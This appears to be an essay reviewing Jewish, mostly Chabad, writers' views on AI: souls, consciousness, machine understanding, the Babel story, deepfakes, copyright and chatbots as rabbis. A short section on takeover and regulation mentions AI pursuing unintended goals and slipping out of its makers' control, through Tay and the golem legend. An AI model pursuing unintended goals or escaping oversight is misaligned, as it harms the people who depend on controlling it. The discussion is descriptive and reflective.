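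The parrot is also an imperfect model for an LLM, which has no throat and gets its language from what people have written. At the summit, Rubin explained the Rebbe's view that broadcasting Torah fills the metal wires with divine meaning. On this view, a machine can carry a soul's words, which raises the question of what becomes of those words when a machine learns from millions of authors and recombines them. Rubin could reply that a chatbot's sentence, unlike a radio talk, has no speaker who means it. He does not make this argument, but it seems better than the one about the parrot.

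Rubin grants at the start of the essay that LLMs can mimic every genre of human writing, and that their artificial podcasts are a bit flat, like many conversations between people. He gives no formal verdict on LLMs. The closest he comes is his remark that machines may produce intelligible language in all sorts of ways, "but only humans discover their souls through speaking". He ends with his own experience of living by the Torah in the 21st century, and says the strain of belonging to two cultures helps him tell his own thoughts from those he has merely absorbed. This is advice for people who don't want to talk like a machine, whatever they think about machines.

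### Freeman's unanswered questions

Freeman opens *Human Language Intelligence and Torah* by asking how a machine talking differs from a human speaking, whether intelligence can exist without a soul, how language relates to intelligence, and whether a machine can be alive. He doesn't mention machines after the introduction, so readers have to infer most of the answers from what he says about stones, carrots and rabbits.

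He arranges the world in the traditional four levels, with the stone at the bottom. According to the Kabbalistic work *Eitz Chaim*, even a stone has a soul of sorts, which binds its elements together and without which it would vanish as though it had never existed. But a stone changes only when something acts on it. A carrot grows, but does nothing else. A rabbit wants things and moves because it has decided to.

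On this scale, a computer seems to belong with the stone, so it is not alive. A program that works for hours and chooses its own next steps looks a little more like the rabbit. Freeman would presumably answer that the program doesn't want anything. That may be right, but he gives no way to distinguish a machine that wants something from one that only acts as if it does.

Mordechai Lightstone is blunter, telling J. Weekly that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities, will never "truly be alive from a Torah point of view". The paper gives his reason as the belief that only humans have a *neshama*, a soul, in a body that God created. That reason alone doesn't establish his conclusion, because a rabbit has no human soul either and is alive. The same article quotes a writer named Spokoiny, who asks what difference it makes whether a body is silicon or carbon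 if it fulfils the same functions. Lightstone considers the difference decisive because he believes God made only the carbon body to house a soul.

On Freeman's account, nothing exists without a soul, so intelligence would need one too, though not necessarily a human one. Animals have minds, he writes, and many can do mental tasks that no human can. He calls the intellect "only the beast of the soul". A very clever machine would therefore threaten human uniqueness no more than a very clever animal does, which is close to Rubin's position.

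In Freeman's essay, language ranks above intellect because the mind remains a self even when it reaches for something higher, while speech draws on a place in the soul where self and other have not yet divided. When people talk, Freeman says, they attend even more to what the other person is hearing than to what they themselves are saying. His contrast between this and broadcasting is the closest the essay comes to an answer about talking machines.

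He has difficulty with *otiot*, the Hebrew word for letters, which in Chabad thought also means the articulations that carry something from the soul outward. Without them, he says, humans would have no consciousness, and there would be no abstraction or generalization. But LLMs do generalize, so either they have otiot in some sense or abstraction is possible without them.

Freeman describes words as shared tools, "detached from you entirely", so he might say that the machines borrow our words. He also says that no human being ever thinks alone, because the voices of thousands of others converse in every mind, which would also describe a language model quite well.

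### Does a graph understand currency?

In his earlier essay on the Tower of Babel, Freeman writes that LLMs, in predicting the next word, end up modelling its meaning, context and mood. But a graph can model currency movements, he points out, and no one thinks the graph understands what currency is. He sees no reason to believe that a chatbot understands or feels anything either.

The comparison with a graph is a useful warning that something can represent money without knowing about it. But a graph of last year's exchange rates can't explain to a child why countries have different currencies, or work out what a traveller should do with leftover yen. People who want new answers from a graph have to do the thinking themselves, whereas an LLM does that work for them, often on questions nobody has asked in quite that form before.

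*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses evidence about the internal workings of these systems to argue that they do more than match surface patterns of words. One of its examples is a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. To test whether the model used this pattern, they raised the pattern's strength to ten times its normal maximum. When someone then asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

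So the pattern helps produce the model's answers. Redrawing a line on a currency graph has no such effect, because nothing in the graph uses the line. Beckmann and Queloz also describe models that apparently memorize their training examples, then suddenly start getting unseen ones right. When this happens, a model's inner workings usually become simpler, as if it had replaced a long list with a rule. They do not claim that models always work this way. Shallow shortcuts operate alongside the deeper mechanisms, often in the same model.

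Freeman could replace the graph with a simulation. Economists can use a central bank's computer model of the economy to answer new questions about interest rates, yet hardly anyone thinks the model understands money. Being able to answer new questions is therefore not enough to show understanding. But economists wrote their own concepts into the bank's model, whereas an LLM forms concepts in training and can apply them to banking, a novel about debt or a quarrel over a restaurant bill. This makes it hard to say what the LLM lacks, unless it is experience.

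Whether Freeman is right depends largely on what he means by "understand", a word that, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes, has no agreed definition. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from human understanding, which comes with a body and experience, and says LLMs lack the human kind. Freeman's denial is reasonable if he means human understanding, but the evidence is against him if he means functional understanding. Because he says only that he sees no reason to believe a machine understands, evidence could change his mind but not Rubin's.

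### Soul, consciousness and understanding

The Chabad writers tend to move between soul, consciousness and understanding without noting the change. A soul, in their sense, comes from God. Consciousness means that it feels like something to be someone. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and controlling action. A system could have access consciousness, and understand a great deal in the functional sense, without feeling anything.

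| Author | Soul | Consciousness | Understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rubin | Implies that machines lack the human, speaking soul | Thinks language is the more important question | Does not rest his case on it |
| Freeman | Implies that a machine has at most the soul of a stone | Sees no reason to think a chatbot feels anything | Sees no reason to think a chatbot has any |
| Lightstone | Denies it to machines | Not addressed in his remark | Not addressed in his remark |
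| Gotlib | Could accept an "artificial soul, so to speak" | Thinks it possible, but doubts it would be like ours | Says AI can recognize its flaws if prompted |

Rabbi Steven Gotlib, who shared the panel with Rubin, is the only one of the four who leaves the question open. The host asked both men to complete the sentence "The human being is the only being that…". Rubin said "that speaks". Gotlib said that only humans can recognize their own flaws, and soon added "unprompted", since an AI can do so when asked. Koppel had warned about this kind of answer. A programmer can have an AI review its own work automatically, without anyone prompting it.

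His main argument is about consciousness. He had the audience close their eyes for 20 seconds and notice that something remained between their thoughts. He said that this something is who we are, and that the hard problem is why it exists. Gotlib's *Toward a Jewish Theology of Consciousness* favours panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world and present to some degree everywhere. A conscious machine is less strange on this view. In support, Gotlib quotes the *Tanya*, the main work of Chabad's own founder, Shneur Zalman, in which God fills the world as a soul fills a body.

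Rubin shares some of this. In an 18Forty episode with the philosopher Philip Goff, he traced a possible "Jewish panpsychism" to the Kabbalist Isaac Luria, who found a divine spark even in inanimate matter. Chabad thinkers added an argument from Maimonides that if God is at once the knower, the knowledge and the thing known, then the world God knows is itself divine. On this view, a robot would have whatever spark its metal has, which contradicts the golem article, and Rubin would have to say that it lacks the human spark.

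Panpsychism does not show that a chatbot is conscious, because billions of slightly conscious particles might never add up to a single mind, a difficulty that Gotlib discusses at length. Experiments do not settle the question either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) says that its results could arguably count as evidence of access consciousness but do not bear directly on phenomenal consciousness.

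Gotlib thinks an AI would probably not have a sense of self like ours. But he said that if one showed every sign of consciousness, he would treat it almost as he treats his 15-month-old daughter, and would worry about it growing up around people who taught it sociopathy. When someone asked about rights for AI, he said it might be "better to be safe than sorry". He pointed out that he did not know the audience was conscious either, and was only inferring it from their behavior.

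Rubin did not answer the question about rights. He had already said that he was sceptical about AI and might be at the wrong conference. His story about the angels still suggests a reply, because someone who expects a perfect imitation will not take a convincing performance as evidence. Gotlib could respond by asking how Rubin knows that the people in the room are not angels.

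## Risks, responsible use and rabbinic authority

People already use chatbots to write sermons, create fake photographs and look up Jewish law. Tzvi Freeman's essay on the Tower of Babel, which compares a chatbot to a currency graph, is mostly about how these tools affect their users.

### Building without a purpose

In Genesis, people who all speak one language settle in a valley, learn to bake bricks and start a tower that will reach the sky. God confuses their language and they scatter. Freeman begins with the old puzzle of what was so bad about a construction project, which the Bible never explains. He answers that the builders had no reason to build. Bricks were a new technology, and once people found that enough of them made something astonishing, they kept piling them up to become famous. Freeman concludes that anyone who uses technology without a purpose becomes its slave.

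He supports this with a midrash in which nobody paid attention when a man fell off the tower and died, but the builders sat down and wept when a brick fell. *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*, by the privacy specialists Polonetsky and Tene (2026), retells the story and explains that the builders wept because it took a year to haul a brick to the top. Freeman sees the same values in the treatment of factory workers during the Industrial Revolution, and in fascism and communism.

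But in Genesis the builders of Babel did have a purpose, which was to avoid being scattered. Freeman also treats building to make money or beat a competitor as building without purpose, though both are clear aims. He must mean a good purpose. That is more plausible, but it weakens the claim about slavery, because a fraudster who uses a chatbot to rob pensioners knows what he wants and fully controls his tool.

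Freeman asks why inventions meant to help people end up devaluing them, and he blames efficiency. Machines run best when everyone is alike, so human differences become a source of error and expense. He writes that any two people differ in only about 0.1 percent of their genes, and he credits that difference with art, love and self-worth. The Talmud prescribes a blessing for someone who sees a multitude of Jews, praising God for knowing all secrets, because no two people in the crowd think or look alike.

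Recommendation systems are Freeman's modern example. He thinks it is easier for a platform to change its users' behaviour to fit a data type than to adapt its service to each user. He quotes a writer on how Spotify keeps suggesting lullabies to someone who played one for a couple of weeks to get a child to sleep. Freeman blames these systems for polarization, depression and harm to teenagers' self-esteem, but he cites no research. The lullaby example shows a milder problem, since Spotify misjudged the parent's taste but didn't change it. LLMs also complicate the argument about efficiency because a chatbot, unlike a brickmaker, can tailor its answer to each person's unusual question at hardly any extra cost.

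His complaint about LLMs is different. He says they flatten what people feed into them. One app will turn a Talmudic discussion into an audio workshop, but in his view it removes the difficulties that would have sent a student in a new direction. Another will turn a kabbalistic text into a podcast, complete with coughs, but the result sounds like a general message that all religions are the same.

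But Freeman also hopes that LLMs can repair what went wrong at Babel. God stopped the tower by taking away the shared language that let many minds work together, and a model of everybody's words might restore that ability. Freeman says that medicine, energy conservation and urban planning are too complex for any one kind of specialist, and that people with well-defined aims have already made advances in these fields using LLMs, though he gives no examples. He suggests that the scattering of the people at Babel was not a punishment, because they had to become different before they had anything distinct to contribute.

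He says that before using any tool, people should ask what they want to achieve and what unique value that would give the world. The first question is useful to almost anyone, but the second would rule out most of what people do with computers, such as tidying a spreadsheet. It works better as a test for things they intend to publish. The essay's AI-made pictures of the Tower of Babel might not pass it, since many such pictures already existed.

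Freeman admits that individuals can do only part of the work. He blames much of the abuse of technology on a "fiduciary infrastructure", presumably the duties that make companies put shareholders first, and says governments have largely ignored it or perhaps helped create it. Lightstone, in his essay for *Sapir*, asks builders as well as users to put sacred purpose ahead of pragmatism and, where necessary, profit. Neither explains what would persuade a company to do so.

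Pope Leo XIV also uses the story of Babel in his May 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, and presents Nehemiah's rebuilding of the walls of Jerusalem as the alternative to another tower. Freeman would rather rebuild the tower properly, though he also ends with Jerusalem and the Temple that Moshiach will build there.

Polonetsky and Tene are more worried about who controls AI's development. They follow Rabbi Jonathan Sacks, who read Babel as the Bible's first criticism of empire, and point out that two governments and about half a dozen companies hold most of the computing power, money and talent behind advanced AI. This is a problem for Freeman's hope for a "diverse oneness". If an LLM became humanity's common language, one of those companies would probably own it, and Freeman doesn't discuss that.

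### Fakes, cloned voices and copied work

The subtitle of Gabay's piece on ethical principles lists human dignity, justice and responsibility. Nearly everyone already accepts principles this broad, and the difficulty is in applying them. One test is deepfakes, which Gabay's biography describes as a threat to democracy.

A Chabad.org reader asked whether other people could use AI to copy his voice or face without permission. The reply begins with the principle that nobody owns his own body. It is on loan from God, so a person cannot even authorize someone else to hit him, nor can he claim his voice as property. According to the author, Jewish law deals in obligations more than rights, so it is more useful to ask what other people must not do.

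People who use a cloned voice must not deceive listeners. The Talmud calls such deception *geneivat da'at*, literally stealing someone's mind. Its standard example is a host who lets his guests believe he opened a cask of wine in their honour when he had to open it anyway to sell it. A cloned voice could deceive listeners in the same way. Someone who uses one may also be liable for causing embarrassment or lost income, and has to obey any local law on the matter.

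The rule against deception protects the audience more than the person whose voice is cloned. If a company clones a singer's voice and labels the song as AI, it has deceived nobody, so the singer has to rely on the rules about damage or on the state.

*What Is the Jewish View on AI and Intellectual Property* offers artists even less help. It describes a 19th-century dispute over a commentary on the Code of Jewish Law, which a rabbi named Bamberger had published without permission, adding his own notes. Rabbi Shmuel Valdberg allowed this because he thought that nobody could own a text and that rabbis issued only temporary bans on copying, to encourage publishers. Rabbi Yosef Shaul Nathanson held that an author's right lasts forever. Rabbi Yitzchok Shmelkes agreed with Valdberg that the Torah gives no such right, but he forbade the copying because the government did.

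Applied to AI, Valdberg's view would permit everything, and Shmelkes's would require following the law once it is clear. The author says that even Nathanson's view applies only to republishing a work, so it would allow a picture that barely resembles the original. The author ends by recommending that people credit their sources, but people using an image generator usually have no way to do this.

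An earlier case in the same article might help artists more. In 1550 a printer brought out a cheaper copy of an edition of Maimonides. Rabbi Moses Isserles considered this unfair competition and forbade Jews to buy the copy until the original publisher had recovered his investment. A rabbi who thought AI imitations were making it impossible for illustrators to earn a living could reason the same way, though the author does not suggest this.

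The piece on ChatGPT's image generator is lighter. A rabbi from Hackensack shows readers a picture of himself being knighted by King Charles and congratulates his fellow knights, then admits he made the picture with ChatGPT. He calls the present "The Fake Era" but doesn't blame AI for all of it, since advertisers were airbrushing models long before. He takes comfort in a cheerful Hasidic song in which everything is vanity and there is nothing but God, and suggests that constant fakery can remind people of what is real. This may well console a Hasid, but it doesn't help a voter find out whether a video is genuine.

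### Takeover and regulation

In these pieces the harm comes from people deceiving one another, or from systems that treat people as less than they are. The 2016 essay on Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, raises the idea of a takeover more directly. *Judaism and Artificial Intelligence* introduces it by asking whether an AI takeover would look like this, and whether the AI is "a he, a she, an it, or an us". "Us" suits Tay because it learned its racism from Twitter users. In a takeover like that, a machine would repeat people's own worst behaviour back to them, and it would not have to want power to do so.

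Apart from the home-robot essay's passage on Roko's Basilisk, the closest thing to a worry about losing control of AI appears outside Chabad.org, in the newsletter of Tech Tribe, a Chabad-affiliated group for Jews who work in technology, which Lightstone directs. *Children of Man, Children of G-d*, published there in spring 2026, retells the legend of the golem of Chelm, which grew out of control and scarred its maker. Lightstone says that people must keep their creations subordinate to human dignity and divine purpose, or the creations may do harm that nobody can foresee.

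He thinks the danger begins when people talk about AI as if it had emotions or a soul, because they risk making it an idol. He says such talk also feeds back into the models and makes them sound more conscious, which is a good reason to be suspicious when a chatbot says it has feelings. But the golem legend is a poor illustration of the danger of idolatry. Nobody in it worships the golem, and Rabbi Eliyahu knew what he had made, but the golem hurt him because it kept growing.

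Polonetsky and Tene acknowledge that an advanced AI might pursue unintended goals, but they are at least as concerned that AI will design markets and institutions too complicated for people to follow. They cite a midrash in which one builder at Babel asks for an axe, his partner hands him a shovel, and they start to fight.

Chabad.org's writers mostly treat regulation as something to obey. The answers on cloned voices and on copyright both rely on the Talmudic principle that the law of the land is the law. Freeman complains that governments have been negligent, but neither he nor the two answers propose a rule that a government should adopt.

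### Why a chatbot is not a rabbi

"Can AI Replace Rabbis?" discusses a risk to rabbis' own work. The rabbi who wrote it jokes that asking him is like asking an employee about automation, and adds that many rabbis would gladly hand over the work to have more time to study. He assumes that AI cannot replace a rabbi as a mentor, because it has no life experience and cannot empathize, and focuses on whether people may ask a chatbot their halachic questions.

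He accepts using AI to find texts, reach a wide range of sources and summarize the opinions in them. He does not trust it to decide what someone should do, partly because it makes mistakes and misses the historical and practical context of a ruling. This objection gets weaker as the models improve. The article has no date, so readers cannot tell which generation of chatbots he had in mind.

He also objects that developers build a point of view into a system and may leave out opinions they dislike. Lightstone makes a similar point about developers' worldviews in Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026). An informal test by Moment, a Jewish magazine, gives this some support. Its writer asked ChatGPT and Rebbe.io, a Jewish chatbot built on ChatGPT, who should pay under Jewish law when a borrowed car breaks down because of a fault its owner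 did not know about. The two chatbots gave opposite rulings. Their different set-ups may explain this, but chatbots sometimes contradict themselves when asked the same question twice.

Better design could reduce the bias, for instance by making a chatbot present every serious opinion. Human rabbis have leanings too, but people usually know what kind of rabbi they are asking, and a biased rabbi misleads only one community. A popular chatbot could give the same slanted answer to everyone who asks.

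The author then argues that even if engineers solved both problems, the chatbot still could not rule. A rabbi needs *shimush*, an apprenticeship in which he watches an experienced rabbi decide real cases. In the Talmud, one sage calls a scholar who skips it an ignoramus and another calls him a boor, however much he has read. The Rebbe insisted that people take their questions to a practising rabbi who had served an apprenticeship, not just to anyone with the title. A rabbi also needs *mesorah*, inherited tradition, which includes stories about how earlier rabbis applied a rule and when they chose not to.

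This argument concerns both skill and standing. A machine may be able to acquire the skill. If rabbis recorded their decisions and corrected a chatbot's attempts over thousands of cases, it might learn much of what an apprentice picks up, and the site's "Ask the Rabbi" service would supply plenty of material. But the author holds that a rabbi must have ordination as well as shimush, and a chatbot will not be ordained, however accurate it becomes. When The Jerusalem Post asked Rebbe.io whether a robot could become a rabbi, it likewise replied that a rabbi had to be an ordained human being.

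The author's last objection is that God helps a rabbi who rules with proper preparation, humility and fear of heaven. He illustrates this with a story about Yechezkel Landau, rabbi of Prague from 1754 to 1793. Some scholars who doubted Landau's qualifications brought him a set of invented cases, made as misleading as possible. He solved all but one. When they pointed out the mistake, he told them he was sure the case was not real. He explained that a human mind is too limited to work out God's will, but the Torah gives human beings the job anyway, so God guarantees the result when a rabbi sets aside his ego to answer a real question. God makes no such promise for a trick question, where only the rabbi's honour is at stake.

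The author says only that nobody has any assurance that God helps algorithms, not that God refuses to. That may be enough for a believer, since it is easy to choose an adviser with a guarantee over one without.

Someone who doesn't share the belief can't check it, because if a rabbi gets a real case wrong, a defender can always say that the rabbi was proud or badly prepared. The quarrel over the pirated commentary is also awkward for the belief, because learned rabbis gave contradictory rulings on a real case. The Talmud offers an answer when it says of two rival schools that the words of both were those of the living God. But if contradictory rulings can both have divine help, the guarantee can't mean that the rabbi had only one right answer to find.

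Even an unbeliever can learn something from the story. Landau's reply suggests that the made-up questions people use to test chatbots are the wrong test. A chatbot might well beat a rabbi on them, but a rabbi with a worried person in front of him can ask what she left out, and will have to face her if he is wrong. Rav D (2023), in *The Robot Rabbi and the Human Pupil*, makes a related argument without relying on divine help. He asked an AI "rabbi" for an insight into the story of Jacob and Esau and got a moving paragraph about reconciliation. He objects that the chatbot had never lost a friend, and that people learn how to live from teachers who have tried out the lesson themselves. His argument is more convincing for forgiveness than for questions of law, such as whether a pot is kosher.

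### Chabad's own chatbots, and one that may not be

Rav D called the chatbot he tried "Chabad's new AI 'rabbi'". He did not name it, but it was probably Rebbe.io. The evidence that Chabad runs that site is poor and comes mainly from the chatbot, which told The Jerusalem Post that it followed Chabad teachings and was "proud to be a part of" the movement. A chatbot can be wrong about who made it, and the newspaper names no person or organization behind the site. The newspaper also dates its development to 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so either somebody rebuilt it later or one of the accounts is mistaken. The site warns that its AI rabbi can give wrong answers and tells users to check with a human rabbi.

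JEMai has a much clearer origin. Jewish Educational Media, which keeps the film archive of the Rebbe's talks, launched it as an AI assistant for searching them. According to CrownHeights.info's *JEM Launches AI-Powered Access to the Rebbe’s Teachings*, JEMai draws on recordings and interviews rather than composing teachings itself, and links to the source of every answer. Scholars reviewed its output before the launch and continue to monitor it.

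This is close to the use that the article on rabbis allows, and the links let people check what the Rebbe said. But the launch announcement in COLlive also invites people who want practical advice. The Rebbe often gave advice to one person about one situation, and a user who finds it through a search has to judge whether it applies to him, even if the quotation is accurate. Shimush is supposed to teach this kind of judgment.

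The Orthodox Union, a large organization outside Chabad, faced the same difficulty when it released an AI app for Torah study in March 2026. It told users not to rely on the app for practical halachah. Jewish Insider reports that Rabbi Netanel Wiederblank of Yeshiva University asked what the point of the app was in that case. Study is an obvious answer, but his doubt is reasonable, because someone who asks whether she may reheat soup on the Sabbath and gets a clear summary of the opinions is quite likely to act on it without calling a rabbi.

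In *Chabad's Lesson for the AI Age*, Lazar Price describes wider use of AI in the movement. Automated systems answer common Jewish questions at all hours, AI transcribes and translates classes, and some rabbis use ChatGPT for sermon ideas. She thinks all of this works only if it leads people to meet, because software can't notice that a guest at the Sabbath table looks homesick. Rabbi Yossi and Rochele Krinsky used AI in roughly this spirit to look for a place in Europe with a Jewish community but no Chabad. The result was Slovenia, where the movement appointed them its first resident emissaries in 2026.
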